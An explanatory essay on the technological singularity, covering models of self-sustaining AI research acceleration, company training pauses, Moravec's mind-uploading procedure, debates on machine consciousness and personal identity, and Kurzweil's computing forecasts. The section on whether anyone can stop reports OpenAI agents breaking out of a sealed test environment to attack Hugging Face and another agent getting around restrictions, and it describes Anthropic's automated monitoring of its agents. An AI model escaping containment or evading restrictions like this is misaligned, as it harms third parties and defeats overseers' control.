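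If an agent is excellent at watching training runs but poor at writing core software, the feedback loop can run only as fast as the core software is written. Someone who saw only the 79 percent figure would expect a much faster loop than someone who saw the 75 percent failure rate.

### Does the loop sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses such evidence to model when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more people or chips. The economists, led by Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, call this "self-sustaining acceleration". They distinguish it from an intelligence explosion, in which capability becomes infinite in finite time. Good had written that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that could design better machines. In their model it may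 not follow, even if AI does all the research, because ideas may get harder to find too quickly.

Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, r in the simple model. The second is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and the third is how much more capable AI becomes when its software gets more efficient. In the simple model, the second and third multiply to exactly 1 because doubling efficiency doubles research effort, so only r matters.

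They estimate r by dividing two growth rates. Software efficiency and the main inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year, which puts r at about 1, on the boundary. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI tests. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that gain would have to roughly double research effort, or raise it by about 15 percent per point.

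The evidence on that last figure is poor, as the economists admit. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Engineers at Anthropic have since told the company in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, while 15 percent per point would require a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

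The fourfold gain is probably too high, since it is self-reported and research needs more than labour. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2 to 4 percent per point.

The conclusion depends heavily on r, however. The tripling of efficiency is an estimate for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. Using that number and changing nothing else raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent per point, which 9 percent would exceed. But the inputs to research may also have grown faster, which would lower r. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Nobody outside the companies has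 the data to settle this, and the economists publish a list of the measurements they would like the companies to release.

They also think the return per point is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, both of which were useless for research. The current rate could therefore be much higher than the average over a year and a half.

Even if the loop crossed the threshold, it could fall back below it. AI systems doing research need chips for experiments as well as to run, and in 2024 OpenAI spent about 90 percent of its research computing on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. Some improvements are also limited, since software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies too if AI can improve only some of the processes involved in training. For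 this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", periods of rapid improvement that stall on tasks AI can't yet do.

They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help optimise AI software from the broad ones that matter to everyone else. AI might improve quickly in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and slowly in messier work. That would be a real acceleration, but it would not meet step 1, which requires machines to exceed people at nearly all intellectual work.

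Forecasters also disagree. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective computing, which counts both chips and better software, would triple by 2029. The median "superforecaster", a person with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

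### Whether anyone can stop

People might still be able to switch off a loop that accelerates. Vinge thought competition would prevent this, because anyone who stopped would only ensure that someone else got there first. In 2026, however, several companies stopped, at least in part.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a sealed test environment during an internal evaluation, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a message that mentioned the attack. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing control of the agents would be only half of what "Singularity" implies, and that the AI would also have to set its own goals and keep itself going. These agents were still working on a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them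 down, although late. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, and the company did not work out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened security and monitoring. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* notes that the company did not "halt all research".

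Further pauses followed. Anthropic (2026) said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. After another agent got around its restrictions in September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, and Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

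Companies in a fierce race gave up time, and in one case a product, without waiting for their rivals to do the same, which is some evidence against Vinge. But the pauses were partial, and the companies made them to fix particular faults. On 6 September, in the same post in which it acknowledged the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported "strong progress" towards the AI researcher it is aiming to build by March 2028. Pausing to fix faults and then continuing is much as Vinge expected companies to behave.

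In June 2026 Anthropic made the same argument as Vinge, saying that if one laboratory paused alone, the only result would be a different leader. Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing this. It proposed a way for the leading laboratories in several countries to slow down or pause together, with each able to verify that the others had done so. Vinge never considered verification, which is the obvious answer to his argument if it can be made to work.

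By mid-September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay asking for government regulation and a wider slowdown, and Altman had also urged a slower pace. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Altman and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, argued that the companies could pace themselves.

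The refusal makes a slowdown less likely, but it doesn't confirm Vinge's argument that governments would press on even if they understood the danger and were terrified of it. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax has a simpler reason to press on. A government that believed Amodei and raced anyway would be better evidence for Vinge's claim.

Local communities, as well as companies and presidents, can slow AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. If AI progress keeps needing more chips, a town council that refuses a building permit slows it a little. Vinge's account of rival powers racing did not consider this kind of opposition.

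Existing models keep working during a pause in training, and the harder question about a point of no return is whether a company could now do without them. Anthropic's main internal platform had around 30,000 agents running at once in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Anthropic could switch the agents off, but it would then have to find people to do work that Claude now leads or shares in, and no company has yet tried that.

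## Hans Moravec's 1988 procedure for moving a mind into a machine

The novelist Arthur C. Clarke had already used the idea of moving a mind into a machine in fiction when George Martin, a specialist in ageing at the University of Washington, published a short proposal for immortality in a scientific journal in 1971. *First mind uploading proposal, 1971* (Prisco, 2010) quotes the main passage. Martin assumed that people could keep brains frozen until scientists had learned to read the stored information out into far more powerful computers. He expected these people to join a family of "post-somatic" hybrids, beings that had left the body behind, and contribute to culture faster than anyone can now imagine. The passage leaves the hard part, reading the information out of the brain, to future research.

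In the late 1970s Hans Moravec was programming a vehicle to find its way around obstacles with a television camera, and the computer took several minutes to process each picture. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay for the magazine *Analog*, he estimated that computing power equal to a human brain's would cost about a million dollars within ten years. Such machines could work as engineers and improve themselves, and people would "simply be outclassed". He thought this mostly acceptable, since the machines would carry human culture onward. But "for the egomaniacs among us" he described an operation that would let a person keep up with the machines. He rejected genetic engineering because an improved human would still be made of protein, which survives only in a narrow range of temperature and pressure.

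The rise of the machines is therefore Moravec's reason for downloading, and it would also provide the surgeon, who is "probably a machine", but it is not evidence that the operation would work.

### The operation

Moravec gave the operation its best-known form in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. His article *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), adapted from the book, retells it. The patient lies awake in an operating theatre. Beside her is a computer that has no program yet but is powerful enough to run a human mind, which Moravec estimated would take about ten trillion instructions per second. A robot surgeon numbs her skull, opens it and places a hand on the surface of her brain. Instruments in the hand use magnetic resonance to build a three-dimensional chemical map of the first few millimetres, while antennas pick up the pulses passing among the neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements, and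 a thorough understanding of how human brains work in general, to write a program that models the top layer.

The surgeon then checks the program by giving it the same inputs as the living tissue, while a screen shows any difference between their outputs. Once the outputs nearly match, the patient gets a button. While she holds it down, electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the tissue and send the program's output to the rest of her brain. She should notice no difference when she presses or releases the button.

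When the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent. The old tissue still receives signals, but nothing uses the signals it sends, so the hand cuts it away and sucks up the cells. The hand then sinks a fraction of a millimetre deeper and starts on the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty, and the patient has not lost consciousness or even her train of thought. The surgeon lifts out the hand, and her old body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of quiet and darkness, she opens her eyes in a new body, in a style and colour she chose.

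In the *Analog* version, the surgeon worked on clumps of about 100 neurons and wired each one to the computer through tiny relays. A brain of 86 billion neurons has 860 million such clumps, so at one second per clump the operation would take about 27 years. Working in layers would be quicker, since about 200 layers half a millimetre thick would cover a brain ten centimetres deep. But the surgeon would have to model some 430 million neurons at a time and reconnect every fibre that crossed the cut. Strout (1994), in *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, liked the idea but wrote that the complications "boggle the mind".

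Pressing the button briefly also can't show whether the model can form lasting memories, because a brain takes hours or longer to stabilize a new memory. A model could match every pulse for a minute and still be unable to learn, and the patient would find out only after the surgeon had discarded the tissue. A longer trial would help, but Moravec's patient would have to spend days on each layer, and the operation would again take years.

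### Whether the program would be conscious

Moravec says the patient should experience no difference when she presses the button. But if the model is perfect, even for years, the program sends the rest of her brain exactly the signals that the tissue would have sent, so she would say "no difference" whatever had happened to her experience. The button can show that the model is accurate, but not that it is conscious. Measuring outputs therefore can't test this part of step 3, the claim that a mind is a process a computer can run.

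Chalmers turned the difficulty into an argument for substrate independence. He imagined replacing a conscious person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job, until the whole brain is artificial. If the result is not conscious, her consciousness must have disappeared at some point, either suddenly or gradually.

If her consciousness vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron out of 86 billion made the difference between full experience and none. Someone who accepts that could divide the neuron into smaller parts and ask which molecule was responsible. If her consciousness faded gradually, then halfway through she has only a faint trace of experience. She sees a bright red apple as washed-out pink, yet she says and believes that it is bright red, because every process that produces her words and beliefs is running as before. Chalmers finds it very hard to accept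 that a rational, attentive person could be so wrong about what she is experiencing. He concludes that her consciousness probably never faded, and that it depends on how the parts are organised.

A second version of Chalmers's argument uses a switch much like Moravec's button. If the artificial part gave her a different experience, blue where the living tissue gave red, flipping the switch back and forth would make the apple change colour in front of her eyes. She wouldn't notice, since nothing in her thinking would change. He thinks this is even less believable than fading.

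Both versions assume that artificial parts can do a neuron's job exactly, which Penrose denies for computers. They also assume that a person can't be completely wrong about her own experience. Some people blinded by damage to the visual part of the brain insist that they can see, so large errors do happen. Chalmers can answer that these patients' brains process information abnormally, while the brain of the patient halfway through the replacement processes it normally. That is a fair distinction, but the argument still depends on a judgement of plausibility and is not a proof.

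Moravec hardly engaged with the opposing view. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained that he "wastes no time" on alternatives to strong AI, Searle's name for the thesis that running the right program is enough to have a mind.

Searle objects that simulating a process is different from producing it. A computer model of a storm doesn't make anyone wet, and a model of a stomach doesn't digest food. He thinks consciousness is a biological product of the brain, as digestion is of the stomach. He applied this to emulation by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a huge network of water pipes, in which each connection stands for a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Questions in Chinese go in as instructions about valves, and correct answers come out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

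The usual reply to the storm comparison is that simulating some processes reproduces them. A program that simulates a pocket calculator really adds, and one that simulates a chess player really plays chess. An emulated brain would likewise think if thinking is like adding, but it would not be conscious if consciousness is like the wetness of a storm. The storm comparison assumes that consciousness is like wetness, so it can't prove it.

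Searle also considered how gradual replacement might feel to the patient. In one possibility he described in 1992, her experience shrinks while her behaviour stays normal. She realises that she is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears her own voice calmly reporting that she sees a red object. Chalmers effectively objects that her remaining neurons receive the same signals as before, so they do what they would have done anyway, and nothing in her brain could be having the new, horrified thoughts. Searle's position can survive if she doesn't notice the change, but it then implies that her experience fades away while she sincerely believes she is fine.

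Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives a more specific reason to doubt that the computer would be conscious. The theory identifies consciousness with a physical system's power to affect itself as a whole. Its measure, Φ (phi), is roughly how much of that power would be lost if the system were divided where its parts are least connected. If nothing would be lost, Φ is zero and the system experiences nothing. The neurons of the cortex form dense loops, so any division would destroy much of this power. In an ordinary computer, each transistor responds to only a few others, in steps set by a clock, so the hardware consists of small, nearly independent pieces whatever program it runs. Tononi and Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who defends the theory, conclude that an ordinary computer running a perfect emulation of a human brain would not be conscious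 as the human is, although it would talk and behave just as she would.

On this theory, Moravec's patient would lose her experience layer by layer because of the hardware, even though the model is perfect. A machine whose physical connections resembled a brain's could be conscious, so the theory rules out uploading into the sort of computer Moravec had in mind, but not every kind of uploading.

In the best-known reply, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a simple grid of logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain if it were big enough, even though it does nothing anyone would call intelligent. Tononi accepted the result and argued that the grid would be conscious. Many readers take this as a refutation of the theory, but someone who already trusts the theory can treat the grid's consciousness as a surprising discovery. Experiments will have trouble settling the dispute,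 because an emulation would by definition answer every question as its original would.

Another objection concerns the kind of consciousness that would result. In *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body*, Bess grants that a downloaded pattern might have some kind of experience, but argues that human consciousness depends on living in a human body among other people, so a mind in a mechanical body would not be recognisably human. Engineers could in principle simulate a body and other people for the program, but they would then have to emulate much more than a brain, and the patient would lose the new mechanical body that was part of the attraction.

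Most specialists who have thought about computer consciousness believe it is possible. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, among them 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. They asked how likely it is that digital minds, defined as computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience, are possible in principle. The median answer was 90 percent and the most common was 100 percent. In separate questions, the median was 88 percent for brain simulations and 70 percent for machine learning systems.

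The sample leans towards believers, as Caviola and Saad warn, because they recruited partly through groups that study digital minds. One respondent pointed out that "possible in principle" could mean logically possible or possible under the actual laws of nature, and the first is much easier to grant. Philosophers of mind in general are more divided. In a 2020 survey, about 36 percent of them accepted or leaned towards functionalism, the most popular theory, which holds that consciousness depends on what a system's parts do.

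### Pattern and body

A conscious program with the patient's memories might still be somebody else. Moravec addressed this objection in an earlier article, *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986), in which a critic argues that the copy is a "self-deluded imposter" and that if the copying destroys the original, the original has died. He called the critic's view Body Identity, because it defines a person by the material of her body. His own view, Pattern Identity, defines her as the pattern and process going on in her head and body, and treats the rest as "mere jelly". On this view, she survives if the process continues.

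Moravec imagined a matter transmitter to separate the two views. The machine scans a person, takes her apart atom by atom and sends the description to a receiver, which builds a duplicate from local atoms. If someone forgets to switch the receiver on, the traveller dies. But the transmitter does the same things to her body on a successful trip, so a believer in Body Identity says that it kills her every time. Moravec answers that on a successful trip her pattern moves from the old body through the beam into the new one and is never destroyed.

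He supports this by comparing a person to a sentence in a book. However many copies of the book are printed, the sentence is still one message, and it lasts until the last copy is gone. The comparison works less well for people because each copy of a person, unlike a copy of a sentence, has something of its own to lose. If two copies of a patient are in different rooms and one has a toothache, that copy gets no relief from the other being free of pain.

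Moravec holds that a person is a process as well as a pattern, and that two running copies drift apart until they are two people. In his view, destroying one copy the instant it arrives kills nobody, but destroying it a year later is murder. He doesn't say when destroying a copy becomes murder, and compares the question to asking when a fetus becomes a person. However, two copies in different places have different experiences from the first second, so the harmless period may be too short to matter.

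Body Identity also has a problem, because a living body constantly replaces its molecules, so a person can't be a particular set of atoms. The view has to mean that a person continues as long as the same living body or brain does, even as its material changes. *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity* shows why people find this attractive by asking the reader to imagine that someone will erase her memory completely and then torture the amnesiac who is left. Anyone who dreads the torture is treating the amnesiac as herself, although little of her pattern remains. Pattern Identity implies that she should grieve over the erasure but has no selfish reason to fear the torture.

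### When the original survives

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers distinguishes three kinds of uploading by what happens to the brain. Destructive uploading takes the brain apart to record its structure, for example by freezing and slicing it, then runs a model based on that record. Gradual uploading replaces a living brain piece by piece, as Moravec's surgeon does. In Chalmers's version, a tiny device attaches to each neuron, learns to imitate it and takes over its work. Nondestructive uploading scans the brain from outside and builds the model without harming the brain. Many people expect destructive uploading to come first, and it is the only kind that resembles what laboratories can do to brain tissue today.

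Moravec's 1986 article also offered a choice of methods. For patients who disliked surgery, he suggested scanning the whole brain at once and then disposing of the old body properly. He also imagined a computer that a person wears for most of her life, until it imitates her well enough to take over at her death. This computer would simulate her rather than emulate her. He credited a slower method to Vinge's novel *True Names*, in which an old woman with advancing senility writes computer routines to replace each ability as she loses it, and hopes to finish before she dies. Vinge left this kind of downloading out of his 1993 list of routes to superhuman intelligence.

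Nondestructive uploading causes the most trouble for step 6, the claim that the result is the original person. After the scan, the patient goes home, but the program also believes that it came in for a scan that morning. It seems obvious that the woman who went home is the patient and that the program is someone new, however similar. Chalmers points out that the program would be related to her in the same way if the scan had destroyed her brain. If the program is someone new when she survives, it is hard to see how destroying her brain could make it the same person as her.

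Mind Matters (2025) makes a similar case against Pattern Identity with three indistinguishable Smiths, who all have the pattern that is supposed to make someone Smith. If the first and second Smiths are both the original, they are the same person. But one could be in Paris while the other is in Rome, so they are two people. At most one of them is the original, and nothing about them favours either.

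A defender of Pattern Identity could avoid the duplicate problem by adding a rule that a person survives only if she has a single successor. But whether the patient survives the operation would then depend on whether a technician in another building ran the program twice. Some supporters of uploading prefer to say that a person can branch, so that both successors continue her life although they are two people. Her ordinary idea of "me tomorrow" would then no longer refer to one individual.

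The philosopher Derek Parfit took a third position, that identity is not what matters in survival. He imagines surgeons dividing a patient's brain and putting each half into a new body, so that two people wake up with her memories and character. Parfit reasons that she would have survived if only one half had taken, as people do survive with half a brain, and that the other half also taking can't make things worse for her. Yet she can't be both people, and there is no reason for her to be one rather than the other. So strictly speaking she no longer exists, but she has everything anyone should want from survival, because there are people psychologically continuous with her. His 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* sets out this argument and makes the same claim about a traveller whose replica wakes up on Mars while the original, damaged by the scanner, is about to die on Earth. Parfit thinks her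 prospect is about as good as ordinary survival.

*Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect*, an article on brain preservation, applies Parfit's view to uploading and concludes that having a successor without an organic body need not mean failing to survive. This preserves the value of downloading but gives up step 6 as the popular claim understands it, because the program would be a successor who gives the patient what she had reason to want, not the patient herself.

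Many people can't believe this when they imagine being the traveller left on Earth. She has a few days to live, and it seems to her that she is going to die and that somebody else will have her career and her children. Moravec expected this reaction. He wrote in 1986 that a person with a fresh backup who still fears death is showing an "evolutionary hangover" from a time when everyone had only one copy. That may be so, but evolution would have given people a fear of death whichever theory of identity is true, so the origin of the fear doesn't show that it is mistaken.

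### Replacing one percent at a time

Chalmers thinks gradual uploading is the safest kind, and he is reasonably confident that a person would survive it. Suppose devices replace 1 percent of a patient's brain each month. After the first month she is surely still herself, since people lose more than that to small strokes. Each later month changes no more than the first. If she remains the same person through each month, then she is still the same person after 100 months, when none of her original neurons are left. She stays conscious throughout, and there is never a second person with a claim to be her.

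The argument has the same form as the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but removing enough grains leaves nothing. Small steps that each seem harmless can add up to a large change, so a reader can accept each month's step and still reject the conclusion. It would be as hard to say when the patient stopped being herself as when the sand stopped being a heap.

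If replacing the brain over 100 months is safe, then replacing it over 100 days should be too, and perhaps even over 100 seconds. If the time keeps shrinking, the operation becomes an instant destructive upload. Anyone who thinks that gradual uploading preserves the patient and instant uploading kills her therefore has to explain why the pace matters. It may matter because each new part needs time to work alongside the old ones and become part of the same stream of experience, but nobody has a theory of how much time this takes. Gradual uploading is a sensible precaution for someone who isn't sure.

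Gradual replacement also avoids the duplicate problem only because Moravec's robot surgeon discards the cells it removes. If the robot kept them alive and reassembled them, the operation would end with both a program that had been awake throughout and a living brain made of all the patient's original neurons in their original arrangement. Thomas Hobbes raised the same puzzle in the seventeenth century about a ship whose owner replaces every plank while somebody else saves the old planks and rebuilds the ship from them. If the rebuilt brain has the better claim to be the patient, then discarding the cells kills the patient. If the program has the better claim, then uninterrupted experience counts for more than matter, which would be a real advantage of the gradual method over slicing a frozen brain.

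People who work on preserving brains have more at stake in this question than most philosophers. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) invited 46 of them to answer a questionnaire between April and June 2025, and 22 did. Biostasis is the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later. One question asked about whole brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself", assuming the best possible emulation, on brain-like hardware if necessary. Thirteen (59 percent) mostly or fully expected that it would revive them and allow continuity of experience, and three more leaned that way. Four mostly or fully expected that it would not, one leaned against, and one was unsure.

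Those answers come from a small group whose careers depend on revival being possible. The wording also combines revival with continuity of experience, which leaves no obvious answer for a follower of Parfit, who might accept that an emulation gives her what matters without being her. The condition about hardware also rules out the objection from integrated information theory. McKenzie and colleagues also report a separate survey in which about half of people interested in cryonics (freezing the dead for later revival) felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

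Philosophers split more evenly on the teletransporter, which raises the question of identity but not of whether computers can be conscious, because the traveller arrives in a living body. In the 2020 survey, 40.1 percent called it death, 35.2 percent called it survival, 10.1 percent were undecided, and 7.5 percent thought there was no fact of the matter.

A working upload wouldn't end the disagreement over whether the original person survives. A brain-preservation practitioner observed that a faithful emulation of an uploading enthusiast would wake up enthusiastic, while an emulation of a sceptic would be distressed to learn what it was. Each would be reporting the opinion its original held before the procedure. Thousands of contented uploads would therefore be evidence that the engineers had worked accurately, but not that anyone had survived.

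### Life after the operation

Moravec claimed that once the patient was in the machine, she could think a thousand times faster by turning up the computer's speed control, which the surgeon had kept on slow to match her old brain. He imagined her researching whether to catch a dropped object while it fell. A glass takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, which would seem to her like six or seven minutes. Moravec also claimed that she could store backups, so that after an accident she would lose only the time since the last backup, and that she could travel to another planet as a laser message.

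She could also edit herself, and Moravec's account then goes beyond one person's survival. Because a month would feel like most of a century, she would first have to make herself less easily bored and then enlarge her memory. Copies that had lived apart could merge their memories, and so could different people. Better skills and knowledge would always be available, so few people would resist swapping their own for someone else's. "In the long run you will remember mostly other people's experiences," Moravec writes, while memories of her own would end up in other minds.

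Vinge doubted that an immortal mind, once it had grown enough, would feel much kinship with the person it began as. Moravec went further, concluding in the 1986 article that in the very long run it makes no difference whether machines carry on human culture alone or with transcribed human beings, because competition would make both the same. He still called mind transfer highly desirable, as a way for people alive at the time to take part in developments that would otherwise leave them behind, though on his account they would do so only at the start, while they remained recognisable.

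## Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2029 and 2045

In Vinge's account, machines bring about the Singularity, and people may or may not benefit. Ray Kurzweil defines it as the event in which humans merge with AI and multiply their own intelligence, so his forecast about machines is also a forecast about human minds. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes a period of change so fast and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Kurzweil is less worried than Vinge about predicting what comes afterwards. He accepts that our present minds can't fully grasp it, but he expects merged minds to keep up, and he describes their lives at length.

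### The law of accelerating returns

Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so each advance makes the next one easier. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns and argues that it makes all information technologies improve exponentially. He gives the equations in an appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). In them, V is the computing power that a dollar buys, and W is the stock of knowledge about building computers. Power is proportional to knowledge (V = c₁W), and knowledge grows in proportion to power (dW/dt = c₂V). Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows exponentially.

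Kurzweil then considers spending, which rises as computers get cheaper. If spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself keeps rising, producing a double exponential, a curve whose exponent grows exponentially. He reports that computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the time he wrote. A double exponential is still finite on every date, unlike the runaway case with r above 1, and Kurzweil uses "singularity" only as a metaphor.

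The equations assume that each new piece of knowledge helps as much as the last, but Thorstad's figures on falling research productivity contradict this. Kurzweil answers that every technology reaches its limits and that engineers then move to another, as they moved from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional molecular circuits, probably made of carbon nanotubes, to come next, but two decades later the industry still makes its chips from silicon.

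He also extends the law back to the origin of life. One of his charts plots milestones in evolution and technology, with the time since each event on one axis and the time until the next event on the other, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall roughly on a straight line. To show that he hadn't just chosen convenient events, he plots fifteen lists from different sources, and 28 "canonical milestones" that the physicist Theodore Modis extracted by grouping similar events.

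Modis rejects the conclusion. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006) he objected that the choice of milestones is subjective, including his own, and that treating them as equally important is a guess. He also thinks that natural growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential until about halfway and then flattens. Both curves fit the past, but the exponential predicts further milestones on the scale of the transistor soon after 2000 and then in ever quicker succession, while Modis's S-curve puts the next one in the 2030s.

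The chart would mislead even if everyone agreed on the events. On a line like this, the gap after each event is a roughly constant fraction of the time since it happened, so the gaps shrink to nothing at the present day, whenever the chart is drawn. A historian in 1900 who knew more about the nineteenth century than the ninth could have drawn a similar line ending in 1900.

### What happens on each date

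Kurzweil forecasts human-level AI for 2029, a date he first gave in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. His criterion is the Turing test, in which judges exchange typed messages with a machine and with people and try to tell them apart. In 2005 he derived the date by estimating that hardware to match a brain would cost about $1,000 by around 2020 and that the software would take about a decade longer. The research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, quotes his remark that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient".

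Kurzweil bases the 2045 date on an estimate of how much computing power the world will buy. He estimates that one brain performs 10^16 calculations per second and rounds the population up to ten billion, for a total of 10^26. He expects the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030. By the mid-2040s, he says, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, so a trillion dollars spent in one year would create a billion times as much intelligence as all humans had in 2005.

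Kurzweil's choice of a billion as the threshold is a judgement about how much would feel like a break in history, since nothing in particular happens at that level. On the same arithmetic, one year's new computers match the intelligence of the whole human race in the early 2030s, but Kurzweil says this won't be the Singularity because it isn't yet a profound expansion of our intelligence. The 2045 date is also less exact than it looks, because the formula in his appendix reaches 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000 in about 2049 and gives only about a fortieth of that in 2045.

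The larger difficulty is that the calculation counts computing as intelligence. More computing transforms human life only if it can do the work that people and ordinary machines now do. The economist William Nordhaus built tests of this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). If the price of computing halves and people buy only 50 percent more of it, its share of their spending falls by a quarter, and the economy comes to depend on whatever is still expensive. If they buy more than twice as much, the share rises, and the economy increasingly resembles its fastest-growing part. Nordhaus therefore looked for signs such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to owners of capital. Most of his tests came out against an approaching singularity, and the trends consistent with one were so slow that he put the date about a century off or later. His data end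 before the AI boom, so they can't show whether the pattern has since changed.

Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) but predicted a smaller gain from merging with machines. In 2005 he said the nonbiological part of our intelligence would be billions of times more capable by the 2040s, and in 2024 he said we would extend our minds "many millions-fold" by 2045.

Other forecasters' predictions have moved towards Kurzweil's date of 2029. He reports that the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from between the 2040s and the 2050s to 2029 by May 2022. In July 2026, Metaculus listed forecasts of August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a more demanding version.

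### How much computing a brain needs

Kurzweil takes his first estimate of the brain's computing power from Moravec, who based it on the retina. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million small regions ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second. From his experience with robot vision, Moravec judged that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions per second in total. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the 0.02 grams of neurons that do this work, so scaling up by weight gives about 10^14 instructions per second, ten times Moravec's figure from the 1980s.

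Two other calculations give similar answers. Lloyd Watts, who modelled the auditory system, needed 10^11 calculations per second to locate sounds as well as a person does. The brain region that does this has at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so his figure also scales to 10^14 for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum took about 10^4 calculations per second for each neuron, which scales to 10^15. Kurzweil rounds up to 10^16 to be safe.

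All three calculations assume that the rest of the brain is about as hard to imitate as the part already imitated. The retina and the cerebellum are unusually regular, and nobody had a program that did the work of the frontal lobes. Still, later estimates are similar. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that matching human performance would take between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second.

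These figures are for simulation, not emulation, so the same program would serve anyone with a working retina. Kurzweil accepts that emulating a particular person would take more computation, because her memories and skills depend on the details of her brain. He counts 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections. Each connection can act a hundred or more times a second, and modelling each event takes about 1,000 calculations, for a total of about 10^19 calculations per second.

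Kurzweil also estimates the capacity of human memory. An expert knows about 100,000 "chunks" of her subject, such as positions in chess. If this is 1 percent of everything she knows, she has ten million chunks, which at a million bits each take up 10^13 bits, or 1.25 terabytes. For an upload, he allows 10^4 bits for each connection between neurons, which makes 10^18 bits, or 125 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes).

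Even the higher figures may be too low. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated about 10^18 operations per second for a model that tracks only the neurons' pulses, 10^22 for one that follows electrical activity along each neuron's branches, and 10^25 if the chemistry inside the cells also matters. Kurzweil says a 1,000-fold underestimate would delay the Singularity by only about eight years, because computing power is growing so fast.

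### What $1,000 buys in 2026

Kurzweil's 2005 formula predicts how much computing power $1,000 will buy in each year. For 2026 it gives about 10^17 calculations per second, ten times his lower figure for a brain.

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card released in 2025 at a list price of $1,999, does about 10^14 operations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. That is 5 × 10^13 per $1,000, about 2,000 times below the formula's figure. Nvidia also advertises about 3,350 trillion "AI operations" per second, which are much less precise. If those are counted as equivalent, the shortfall is about 60 times. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 would shrink either gap by less than a factor of two.

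| | Matching a brain's abilities | Uploading a particular person |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second | 10^16 | 10^19 |
| Memory | 10^13 bits | 10^18 bits |
| Year $1,000 buys the speed, on the 2005 formula | 2023 | about 2031 |
| Year, starting from the RTX 5090 and doubling every 16 months | about 2029 to 2036 | about 2043 to 2050 |

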